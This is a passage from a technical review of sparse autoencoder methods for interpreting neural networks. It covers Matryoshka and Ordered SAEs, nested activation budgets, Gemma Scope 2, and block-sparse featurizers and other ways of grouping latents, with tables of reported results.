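- In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learned professions from biased data, for example with every nurse female. The researchers then deleted the latents for gender and checked whether the classifier became better at recognising professions. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than all six alternatives.
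- In targeted probe perturbation, deleting the latents for one class should harm the classifier for that class and no other. Matryoshka SAEs again had a clear lead.

Most other SAEs became worse on many of these tests as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost all of them.

The Matryoshka atoms also had less in common with one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms to see how well a smaller set of directions could reconstruct them. This second SAE explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK atoms and 42% in Matryoshka atoms.

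However, individual latents were no easier to describe, and their automated interpretability scores were about the same as for BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs also had no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where the true features of the board are known, and they did somewhat worse at high L0. Nested training seems to help most when a researcher wants one latent to cover a whole concept.

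### Blended early latents and the weights of prefixes

Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because a short prefix is in effect a narrow SAE. In hedging, a latent takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Bussmann and colleagues' first prefix has 2,048 latents, well within the range of sizes where Chanin and colleagues found the most hedging. BatchTopK SAEs also showed more hedging than L1 SAEs.

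The later prefixes partly counteract this. In the earlier example, where 30% of inputs are plain red and 10% are crimson, a single latent tilts 17° from r towards c. With two latents, equal weights on both prefixes and no sparsity penalty, the best tilt for the first latent is about 9°. The second latent can then correct crimson inputs exactly, but it cannot correct plain red ones, because that would take a negative activation. The tilt therefore leaves a small, avoidable error in the full dictionary's reconstruction of plain red inputs, but it improves the one-latent prefix.

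The two atoms in this solution are still perpendicular because both have turned by the same 9°. Low similarity between atoms, which Bussmann and colleagues took as a sign of cleaner latents, therefore does not rule out hedging.

The decoder bias can blend features too. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on two independent features. The latent learned the first feature correctly, but the bias contained the second at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency. A Matryoshka SAE uses the same bias in every prefix, so a bias that compensates for features missing from a short prefix is wrong for the full dictionary.

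Giving short prefixes less weight reduces hedging but makes absorption more attractive. In the red and crimson example, with a weight of 1 on the full dictionary, the two effects are:

| Weight of the one-latent prefix | L1 weight above which absorption pays | Tilt towards crimson without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 9° |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 6° |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 4° |
| 0 | 0 | 0° |

No choice of prefix weights removes both absorption and hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that tuning the weights can give cleaner latents than equal weights do, but some of both problems remained.

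Bussmann and colleagues tried weighting each prefix in proportion to the number of latents it adds. For prefixes that end at 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In a shorter training run of 200 million tokens, this version preserved the model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK and better than equal weights. But it did worse than equal weights on absorption and on removing spurious correlations, so they kept equal weights. They did not measure hedging. The blended latents that hedging produces should also make spurious correlations harder to remove, so the result suggests that absorption was the bigger problem for that test, at least with these weights.

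They also tried blocking the gradient from longer prefixes to earlier latents, so that each block learned independently of the blocks after it. Absorption fell at low L0, but sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and the model's predictions all got worse. This fits the calculation above, in which the longer prefix limits the tilt of the first latent.

### Sorting an ordinary SAE after training

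Nested training may be unnecessary if the only aim is a dictionary that can be truncated. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared it with a method that needs much less compute. They sorted the latents of a trained TopK SAE by importance and kept only the top ones.

Sorting latents by mean squared activation always gave better reconstructions than sorting them by how often they fire, as expected from the calculation for perpendicular atoms. Truncating an ordinary SAE is feasible because its latents differ greatly in importance. Mean squared activation falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank over the middle of the ranking, and faster among the last latents.

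Peter and Søgaard trained both kinds of SAE on layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. The Matryoshka SAEs had prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. When they cut a dictionary short they reduced the number of active latents in proportion, so that a quarter of the dictionary had a quarter of the budget. They measured:

- the fraction of variance unexplained;
- the model's normal prediction loss divided by its loss when it runs on the reconstruction;
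- whether pairs of activations that were far apart before reconstruction were still far apart afterwards.

Matryoshka SAEs did better than sorted TopK SAEs on all three measures at every length tested, though the two were nearly equal with the full dictionary. Sorting a Matryoshka SAE's latents after training improved its short reconstructions further, which is possible because training with only three prefixes leaves large blocks of latents unordered.

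The first 16,384 latents of a 65,536-latent SAE, whether nested or only sorted, reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE trained with 16,384 latents. The first 16,384 latents of a sorted 32,768-latent SAE did better still. Peter and Søgaard think this is because the 65,536-latent dictionary splits features among more latents, so each one contributes less to reconstruction.

The ordinary SAEs did better on interpretability. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent and then predicted its activation on other text. The correlation between predicted and true activations was lower on average for Matryoshka SAEs than for TopK SAEs, and about the same as for the public Gemma Scope SAEs. In a second test, the language model judged which highlighted words activated a latent, and Matryoshka SAEs again did slightly worse.

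Within the Matryoshka SAE, the mean correlation was 0.74 for the innermost prefix and 0.57 for the outermost. Peter and Søgaard suggest that the loss pushes the most meaningful features to the front. That explains why early latents are easier to interpret than late ones, but it doesn't explain the Matryoshka SAE's lower average, because rearranging the same features would leave the average unchanged. The late latents must therefore be worse than they would have been under ordinary training, possibly because fewer prefix losses include them.

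The result was also measured on the whole ordinary SAE. Peter and Søgaard did not score pruned SAEs separately because sorting leaves the latents unchanged. But pruning changes which latents remain, and the strongest ones may be easier or harder to interpret than average.

Bussmann and colleagues found no such loss of interpretability. They used a deeper layer, ten times as much training text, BatchTopK, a shorter first prefix and a different scoring test, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different result. There is also a smaller difference between the two studies' results on random prefix lengths. Peter and Søgaard found that drawing a length uniformly at each step improved their Matryoshka SAEs, whereas Bussmann and colleagues found random lengths no better than fixed ones.

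### Measuring order with Ordered SAEs

Wang and colleagues tested whether two training runs put the same latents in the same positions, which neither of the studies above did. They compared Matryoshka SAEs with their Ordered SAE, which uses every prefix. They defined two measures, both of which start by using the Hungarian algorithm to pair the atoms of two dictionaries.

Stability is the average cosine similarity of the pairs. It is 1 if the two dictionaries contain the same atoms, in any order.

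Orderedness compares the positions of the paired atoms. If atom j of the first dictionary is paired with atom μ(j) of the second, and each dictionary has m atoms, then

orderedness = 1 − 6 Σⱼ (j − μ(j))² / (m(m² − 1))

This is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the first two of three atoms swap places, the squared rank differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the orderedness is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

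Their first toy data set had 100 true atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active on each input and some much more frequent than others. The table gives averages over ten seeds:

| | Ordinary TopK | Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | Matryoshka, random prefixes | Ordered SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability between two seeds | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Stability against the true atoms | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
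| Orderedness against the true order | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.007 |

The last row is odd because an added requirement cannot lower the best possible reconstruction error. The true atoms would give the ordinary SAE an error of zero, so it must have stopped at a poor solution. The combination of ordering, gradually reducing the budget and freezing latents one by one evidently made a good solution easier to find.

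Wang and colleagues were also surprised, and ran a second test on 32 atoms in 16 dimensions. When the atoms were about equally frequent, Ordered, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs all reached a stability of about 0.9 against the true atoms. The Ordered SAE's orderedness was about 0.5, higher than the others', but its reconstruction error was higher than TopK's. The Ordered SAE was more ordered in both tests, but its large advantage in recovering atoms depended on the set-up. In the second test, Wang and colleagues also matched the prefix weights to the known frequencies of the features, which nobody can do for a language model.

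They noticed that overall reconstruction error was a poor guide to stability in these data, because an SAE can reconstruct a rare feature badly while barely increasing the overall error. They propose measuring the error separately for each true feature, relative to that feature's size, and averaging over features so that rare and common ones count equally. This measure tracked stability much better, but it requires knowing the true features.

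### Order and stability in language models

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, 80 active per input, and nine seeds for each method. They computed both measures over prefixes of the latents, at a range of lengths. The Ordered SAE's orderedness came close to 0.8. For the Matryoshka SAE with fixed prefixes, orderedness was near 0 over the first 128 latents, which formed a single block, and rose to around 0.5 for longer prefixes.

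The Ordered SAE's early latents were more stable across seeds than those of the Matryoshka SAE with random prefixes. This advantage reversed somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary the Ordered SAE was less stable than both kinds of Matryoshka SAE.

Results on Pythia-70M were similar but less favourable to the Ordered SAE. Its advantage in stability over random prefixes ended after about 128 latents, and the Matryoshka SAE with fixed prefixes was more stable, though less ordered. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different text collections, the Pile and Dolma, stability and orderedness both fell by about 0.1 to 0.2.

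Two Ordered SAEs that started from the same random weights but trained on different datasets had an orderedness of nearly 1 and a stability of 0.8 over the whole dictionary. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the late latents hardly moved during training, and they found that the order of the full dictionary had changed little from its random start. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the shared starting weights. This may also explain why the late latents are unstable across seeds, since each seed starts them in different places and training hardly moves them.

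The same problem complicates another result from Wang and colleagues. They took latents from SAEs with 65,536 latents and added them one at a time to SAEs of the same kind with 4,096, counting a latent as novel if it improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction. The share of novel latents was 74% for BatchTopK, 53% for Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes and 34% for Ordered SAEs. They conclude that a small Ordered SAE misses fewer features. But a latent that has barely trained would also fail to improve the reconstruction, so the lower share might partly reflect poor late latents in the large SAE.

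On Gemma, the Ordered SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the others. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because ordering restricts the set of solutions and because their search for good settings was limited. To compare order and stability fairly, they used SAEs from points in training where the reconstruction errors were similar. The results therefore show the effect of ordering at a given error but not at a given amount of training compute, and Ordered SAEs also take more compute to train. A strict order looks worthwhile for a reader who plans to study only the first thousand or so latents, but a Matryoshka SAE seems the safer choice for the rest of the dictionary.

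### Nesting the number of active latents

A different method is also called Matryoshka SAE. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the whole dictionary available and nest the limits on the number of active latents. For each input, they reconstruct the activation from the strongest latent, then from the strongest 2, 4, 8 and so on, and add up the errors. One version weights all the errors equally, and the other gives more weight to those from smaller limits. After training, they remove the limit, so every latent with a positive value is active.

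This method ranks latents separately for each input, so it does not give them a fixed order. It also does not force a general latent to work without the specific ones, because the strongest latent can be a specific one. The argument against absorption therefore does not apply here.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAEs on embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. For images from ImageNet, with embeddings of 768 numbers and dictionaries of 6,144 latents, their reported shares of zero activations work out to these averages:

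| SAE | Active latents per image | Fraction of variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | about 310 | 0.172 |
| TopK, k = 256 | about 610 | 0.011 |
| Nested, more weight on small budgets | about 1,050 | 0.007 |
| Nested, equal weights | about 1,550 | 0.002 |
| ReLU, L1 weight of 0.003 | about 2,160 | 0.004 |
| ReLU, L1 weight of 0.001 | about 2,750 | 0.002 |

The nested SAEs fall between TopK and ReLU SAEs in sparsity, and they reconstruct activations at least about as well as ReLU SAEs that use far more latents. They also have far fewer dead latents than the TopK SAEs. But the TopK SAEs have well over k active latents, which suggests that they were also tested without their limit of k active latents, although they were always trained with it. Even the sparser nested SAE uses more latents per image than the embedding has dimensions, which is a lot to examine when explaining a single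 image.

The clearest benefit of nested SAEs is that a single one can be used with different numbers of active latents. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only the strongest latents on each image, a TopK SAE trained with k = 32 gave slightly better reconstructions at the smallest numbers of latents, but it stopped improving soon after 32, while the nested SAEs kept improving. Zaigrajew and colleagues also compared atoms with CLIP's word embeddings and could confirm names for 140 latents in one nested SAE, about 2% of its dictionary, including latents for smiles, groups of three and Germany.

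### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

The most prominent public release to adopt nested training is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December. The first Gemma Scope came out in 2024, before the work on Matryoshka SAEs. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the researchers used a version of the Matryoshka loss because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption. It also helps SAEs detect more useful concepts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. Because the decision relied on existing evidence, it does not independently test that evidence.

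*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs use JumpReLU and have between 16,000 and a million latents, with a target L0 between 10 and 150. Absorption tends to be worst in large dictionaries with low L0, so nested training could help these SAEs the most.

The training also penalizes latents that fire very often. This may partly work against the Matryoshka loss, since early latents fire more often than late ones and general features are common. The penalty could also suppress some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues found useful.

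McDougall and colleagues also used the order of the latents to initialize models that cover several layers at once. These models take a lot of compute to train from scratch, so they built the starting weights from the first latents of each single-layer SAE. At first this gave many duplicates, because the important latents of one layer often represent the same concepts as those of the next. They solved this by going through the layers in turn and, for each latent they chose, ruling out the most similar latent in each later layer.

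## Grouping latents into blocks

A Matryoshka SAE divides its latents into blocks by importance, so the latents in one block may have nothing else in common. Researchers can also build blocks from latents that describe the same feature. This suits curved features such as the circle that represents the months, which an ordinary sparsity rule tends to split among many latents. A rule that treats two latents as one unit can represent the whole circle with one pair.

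### The group penalty

A block is a set of latents that the sparsity rule selects or penalises as one unit. If vⱼ is the list of activations in block j, the group penalty is

λ(‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖ + …)

where ‖vⱼ‖ is the L2 norm of the list. With one latent per block, this is the L1 penalty. The block version of L0 counts the blocks that have any nonzero activation, and the block version of TopK keeps the k blocks with the largest norms.

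Take a circle of radius 1 and a block of two latents with perpendicular atoms. If activations may be negative, a point at angle θ has the activations cos θ and sin θ:

| Angle | Activations | L1 norm | Active latents | Group norm | Active blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | 1.37 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1.37 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

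The L1 norm varies between 1 and 1.41, while the group norm is always 1. Grouping therefore removes the incentive to tile the circle. If the atoms in each block are perpendicular unit vectors, a block's norm equals the length of its contribution to the reconstruction. The contributions must sum to a point at distance 1 from the origin, so their lengths sum to at least 1, however many blocks there are. A single two-latent block reaches this minimum at every angle, but a single latent reaches it only where the circle crosses its atom, so adding latents around the circle keeps lowering the L1 penalty.

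A budget can also cause tiling. Suppose the budget leaves only one active latent for the circle. Reconstructing every point to within a distance of 0.1 then takes 16 evenly spaced atoms, and a distance of 0.01 takes 158. With two active latents, two atoms reconstruct the whole circle exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove more generally that if a feature varies in d dimensions and at most k < d latents can be active, the number of atoms needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). A budget of one block avoids this growth if the block has at least d latents.

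The sparsity rule has to keep or drop each block as a whole. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that if the rule could select the latents in a block separately, the block would break up into ordinary latents and its norm would no longer measure the presence of one feature.

A group penalty still shrinks a block's activation vector, but it preserves the vector's direction. Suppose a block's best activations without a penalty are (3, 4), with a norm of 5. A group penalty of weight 2 reduces the norm by 1, giving (2.4, 3.2). An L1 penalty of the same weight gives (2, 3), which also rotates the vector by about 3°. If the block represented months as points on a circle, this rotation would move a point slightly towards a different month.

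The group norm has two weaknesses. It does not discourage duplicate blocks. If two blocks span the plane of the circle and each is active on half of it, the penalty is the same as for one block. The norm also favors merging features that occur together. Two unrelated features with perpendicular directions, both present at strength 1, add 2 to the penalty in separate blocks but only 1.41 in the same block. A budget on the number of active blocks has the same bias, because the merged features use one block instead of two.

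### Block-sparse featurizers

The group penalty comes from statistics, where Yuan and Lin proposed it in 2006 for regression with grouped variables. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) also traces the idea to Hyvärinen and Hoyer, who in 2000 learned features from natural images, where each feature was a subspace of a preset size. Theodosis and colleagues analysed autoencoders with group sparsity in *On the Convergence of Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (2021).

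Fel and colleagues developed block-sparse featurizers to decompose the activations of vision models. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few points, each from a different low-dimensional curve or surface. The main version works as follows:

1. A linear encoder computes b activations for each block, without a ReLU.
2. The L2 norm of each block measures how strongly its feature is present.
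3. The k blocks with the largest norms keep all their activations, and every other block becomes zero.
4. A linear decoder adds up the contributions of the active blocks.

A ReLU would confine a two-latent block to a quarter of its plane, so the activations have to be able to take either sign.

Fel and colleagues tested three variants. The Vanilla variant learns separate encoder and decoder weights. In the Grassmannian variant, the atoms in each block are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder times one learned number. Training gradually breaks this arrangement of the atoms, so the method restores it every 20 steps. The Group Lasso variant does not fix the number of active blocks. It gives each block a learned threshold, shortens the block's activation vector by that amount, and adds a group penalty to the loss whenever too many blocks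 are active.

Their first test used 128 synthetic features in 128 dimensions, with four present on each input. Half were single directions and half were curved, including circles, spheres and helices. For each feature, they found the block whose firing best predicted the feature's presence, then measured the fraction of the variance in the feature's contribution that this block alone reconstructed. The three variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 limit for a method that knows the true subspaces. A TopK SAE scored 0.53, even when a feature could use as many latents as it had dimensions. The data match the assumptions of block sparsity exactly, so the result shows that the method can work but doesn't show that real features have this form.

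On the same data, SMixAE, another method whose units have several dimensions, scored 0.71. The score rose to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues removed SMixAE's variant of the ReLU and replaced its selection rule with their own, which is evidence that these parts of the design matter.

The real network they tested was InceptionV1, an image classifier known to have neurons that detect curves at particular angles. Individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of angles, but a single block of 16 latents was active at every angle. As the angle of a curve went through a full turn, part of the block's activation went around a circle once, another part twice and another three times. These three components accounted for 89% of the variation. The component that went around twice has the same value for curves that point in opposite directions, which may explain why earlier researchers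 found neurons that do not distinguish them.

The researchers rendered scenes with known sun positions and searched DINOv3, a more recent vision model, for blocks that varied with those positions. One block's norm tracked the amount of sunlight on an object, and another block tracked the volume of shadow. Both did so across twelve 3D models, so they responded to the lighting and not to the object.

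### Do blocks give a shorter description?

Adding latents to every block improves reconstruction, so reconstruction quality cannot be used to choose the best block size. Fel and colleagues therefore estimated how many bits it would take to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. The total includes the bits for the list of active blocks, their activations, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

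Grouping latents into blocks makes the list of active units much shorter. Identifying 64 active latents out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits. If the same latents form blocks of four, identifying 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. However, grouping also restricts which latents can be active together.

On DINOv3, the Grassmannian variant had the shortest descriptions with two to four latents per block. The Vanilla variant did best with one to three, so single latents were sometimes the best choice. These comparisons kept the number of blocks fixed, so larger blocks meant more latents in total. The list of active blocks was equally long at every block size, so any reduction in description length came from a smaller remaining error.

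Fel and colleagues conclude that features in DINOv3 have about three dimensions on average, because the stable rank of the blocks levelled off near 3 even when blocks had 16 latents. The stable rank is 1 if a block varies along only one direction and equals the number of latents if it varies equally along all of them. They also measured the effective rank, which gives more weight to the weaker directions, and it was about 10 for the 16-latent blocks in the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants. Most of the variation may lie in about three directions, with smaller amounts in the others.

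Blocks were also better than single latents at detecting ImageNet classes. This comparison is biased towards blocks, because the researchers used class labels to choose the best direction within each block, and a single latent has only one direction. A fairer test compared how smoothly activations changed across an image. With 64 active units, activation maps from blocks of four latents were about five times smoother than those from single latents.

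### Subspace-aware SAEs

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language less well than images. Dalili and Mahdavi tried it on language models, using subspace-aware SAEs (SASA). These SAEs also keep the blocks with the largest norms, but add a penalty that discourages duplicate blocks.

For a block with encoder Eⱼ and decoder Dⱼ, the product Wⱼ = DⱼEⱼ maps an activation vector to the block's contribution. The penalty is the sum over all blocks of the nuclear norm of Wⱼ, which is the sum of its singular values. A block that reproduces a plane exactly has two singular values of 1, so its nuclear norm is 2. Two blocks that both reproduce the plane have a total of 4, even if only one is active at a time, so the penalty favours using a single block.

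Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this penalty can recover a feature's subspace under these conditions:

- the data contain a single feature and no noise;
- its values are spread evenly over a full circle, sphere or higher-dimensional sphere of radius t;
- each block has at least as many latents as the feature has dimensions, d;
- only one block can be active at a time;
- the penalty's weight is positive but less than t²/d.

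Every solution that minimizes the loss then uses the same block for essentially all inputs, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. For a circle of radius 1, the penalty weight must be below 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, the best block reconstructs each point at 0.9 of its true length, so this penalty also causes shrinkage.

The theorem does not cover inputs in which several features are present at once, which is the case SAEs are meant for. The encoder then has to pick out the right blocks from the sum of these features, a problem Dalili and Mahdavi leave for future work. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the best solution.

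Their main experiment used layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. SASA had 4,096 blocks of six latents with 20 blocks active, and the ordinary SAEs had the same total of 24,576 latents with 120 active. All of them trained on 300 million tokens. The table gives averages over three seeds:

| | BatchTopK | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption in the first-letter task | 21.4% | 8.7% |
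| Mean absorption for ten concept families | 55.2% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability score | 87.7% | 83.2% |

The concept families include weekdays, countries and colours. For these, Dalili and Mahdavi scored a SASA block as one unit, but scored the latents of ordinary SAEs individually. SASA also had less absorption in the first-letter task, where they scored individual latents for every method.

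Member prediction tests whether the units that detect a family, such as weekdays, also identify which member a text mentions. A simple classifier used either one SASA block or up to six ordinary latents, chosen for how well they detected the family. A latent that fires only on "Monday" is a poor detector of weekdays in general, so this selection method may have excluded latents that would have helped the ordinary SAEs.

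Despite these gains, SASA left 1.3% of the language-model loss unrecovered, compared with 0.3% for BatchTopK, and its blocks were harder to describe. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a single description may not fit a block that represents several related values.

SASA was also trained with normalised inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate, while the ordinary SAEs used neither. Among the ordinary SAEs, BatchTopK had the lowest full absorption in the first-letter task, lower even than Matryoshka. Bussmann and colleagues had found much lower absorption for Matryoshka than for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, so the results for ordinary SAEs seem to depend heavily on the set-up. The list of training settings doesn't include a weight for the nuclear-norm penalty in the language-model runs, so it is hard to tell how much the penalty contributed.

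Experiments on Mistral-7B suggest that the model uses the subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi found the block that best detected month names and removed its subspace from the model's activations. In prompts where the next word should be a month, the probability of a month name fell from 86% to 41%. Adding a vector from that subspace to the activations on other prompts raised the probability from 6% to 79%, while control vectors raised it to at most 8%. Weekdays gave similar results.

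### Features that still split between blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently tested the Grassmannian variant in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They used a similar set of 128 synthetic features and trained 256 blocks of three latents, with four blocks active. Mean recovery was 0.77, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for Fel and colleagues. The settings differed, and the earlier scores were the best from several configurations, so the method may need careful tuning.

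Over ten seeds, some features, including straight ones, helices and tori, were almost always in one block. Others were in one block under some seeds and split between two under the rest. Every feature was in a single block under at least one seed, so all of them could be recovered. Changing the number of blocks did not stop the splitting. Allowing more active blocks made it worse, and with eight active, every feature split.

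The two blocks that shared a feature usually ended up nearly perpendicular, each covering some of the feature's directions. During training, both began to respond to the feature at about the same time, became more alike for a while, and then moved apart. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learned mostly from the inputs on which it fired, which reinforced the differences between the blocks, but they say they do not fully understand the process. Unlike SASA, the featurizer did not penalize duplicate blocks.

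Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the featurizer chooses blocks. For each input:

1. It goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
2. It skips any block whose subspace overlaps by more than 0.1 with that of a block it has already accepted, and records a win for the accepted block.
3. It stops once it has accepted k blocks.

Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer be active together. Each wins on some inputs and must reconstruct the whole feature alone, so their subspaces become more similar. Once the overlap passes 0.5, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other from inputs where both would qualify. The tournament begins only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks that overlap early in training later learn different features. On data with correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 77%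 to 90%.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP. Most of the features they tested were split among several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. They did not report a test of Tournament Top-K on these models.

### When the block size is wrong

If a block has fewer latents than a feature has dimensions, the feature has to split. In the GPT-2 experiments, reducing SASA's blocks from six latents to two raised mean absorption for concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%. Absorption in the first-letter task rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, perhaps because the first-letter features need fewer dimensions.

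Blocks that are too large can merge features. In the synthetic data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight features in one three-latent block. Merging is harder to recognise in a language model. One SASA block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block. The block could represent one feature for time or several features that often occur together, and its norm would not distinguish these two cases.

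A nuclear-norm penalty could in principle adjust block size by reducing unused directions to zero. In synthetic data, it lowered the average effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks for eight-dimensional features kept a rank of 7.9. The blocks for one-dimensional features still used about four times as many dimensions as they needed.

Blocks can also vary in size. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a mixture of one-, two- and three-latent blocks on their synthetic data. Large blocks tend to have larger norms, so they were selected over smaller ones, even to represent the straight features. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured one-latent blocks too much. Subtracting an amount proportional to block size also failed, as did replacing the budget with JumpReLU and an L0 penalty.

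Blocks of different sizes would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks if each feature had been in the right block, but training did not find that assignment. Once a block of the wrong size had learned a feature, moving the feature to another block would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

### Grouping latents after training

Researchers can also leave the SAE unchanged and look for related latents afterwards. This works with existing SAEs and does not require a fixed group size. A simple method is to group latents with similar atoms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels and colleagues, 2024) used this method. The 2024 paper also described a circular representation of the days of the week.

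Similarity alone can miss members of a group. Atoms a quarter-turn apart on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0, the same as two unrelated atoms in perpendicular directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they fire. They record only whether each latent is active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = 0), then fit an Ising model, which gives each pattern of active latents a probability proportional to

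exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here hᵢ reflects how often latent i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j affect each other's chance of firing, given all the others. Each makes the other more likely to fire if Jᵢⱼ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

A positive or negative coupling between latents can indicate that they belong to the same group. Two latents that span the plane of a circle often fire together. When many latents tile the circle, those for distant arcs rarely fire together, even though they belong to the same feature. Bhalla and colleagues look for sets of latents with strong couplings of either sign. In synthetic data, these sets matched the true features, and the latents in each set together reconstructed the feature's shape.

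In language models, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mix the two arrangements, a pattern they call dilution. Some latents respond to a narrow range of a concept's values, while others overlap and duplicate one another. Their method still found known features and some new ones, but they consider grouping after training unreliable because one latent may contribute to several features.

Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the two approaches on their synthetic data, using a block-sparse featurizer and an SAE with the same number of parameters. They grouped the SAE's latents with two methods based on firing statistics. The table gives the mean recovery of the true features:

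| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping after training closed much of the gap when the features were independent. When they were correlated, latents from different features often fired together, so they were easy to mistake for one group. Recovery did not fall for blocks learned during training, which do not depend on this later step. The correlations in this test were evidently too weak, or of the wrong kind, to cause the merging that a group norm can favor.

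Grouping during training also separates a feature's strength from its value, which an ordinary SAE mixes together. The norm of a block measures how strongly the feature is present, and the activations within the block give its value, such as the month. The axes within a block are still arbitrary, because rotating the activations and atoms together changes neither the norm nor the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues apply principal component analysis to each block's contributions after training and read the activations along the resulting principal components.

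### Grouping inputs instead of latents

In a table with a row for each input and a column for each latent, a block is a group of columns. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, group rows instead. Their inputs include image patches, the small squares that a vision-language model divides a picture into. They want each latent to correspond to one region of the picture, such as a hat, and the patches in that region to share latents.

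To find the regions, they cluster patches that attend to each other in the model and lie close together in the image. For each region and latent, they then compute the L2 norm of the latent's activations over the region's patches. They add two penalties to a TopK SAE:

- The group penalty adds up these norms over latents and averages over regions. If two patches in a region each have one active latent of strength 1, the sum is 1.41 when they share the latent and 2 when they do not.
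- The exclusive penalty adds up each latent's norms over regions, squares the sum and averages over latents. A latent that fires at strength 1 on four patches has a squared sum of 4 if all four are in one region, and 8 if two are in each of two regions.

To avoid shrinkage, both penalties use only whether a latent is active, with a straight-through estimator for the gradient.

Liao and colleagues trained SAEs on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They measured the overlap between the patches that activate a latent and the best-matching region, which is 1 for a perfect match. At layer 15, the penalties raised this overlap from 0.516 to 0.594. The SAEs still explained over 99% of the variance, with about 180 to 215 active latents instead of 256. But the test regions came from the same clustering method as the training regions, so the higher overlap does not show that the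 regions correspond to real objects.

They also tested the penalties separately:

| Penalties | Overlap between latents and regions | Sharing of latents within a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The group penalty slightly increased sharing, as intended. The exclusive penalty made latents match regions better but greatly reduced sharing, perhaps because the easiest way to confine a latent to one region is to make it fire on fewer patches. With both penalties, patches in the same region shared fewer latents than in the ordinary SAE.

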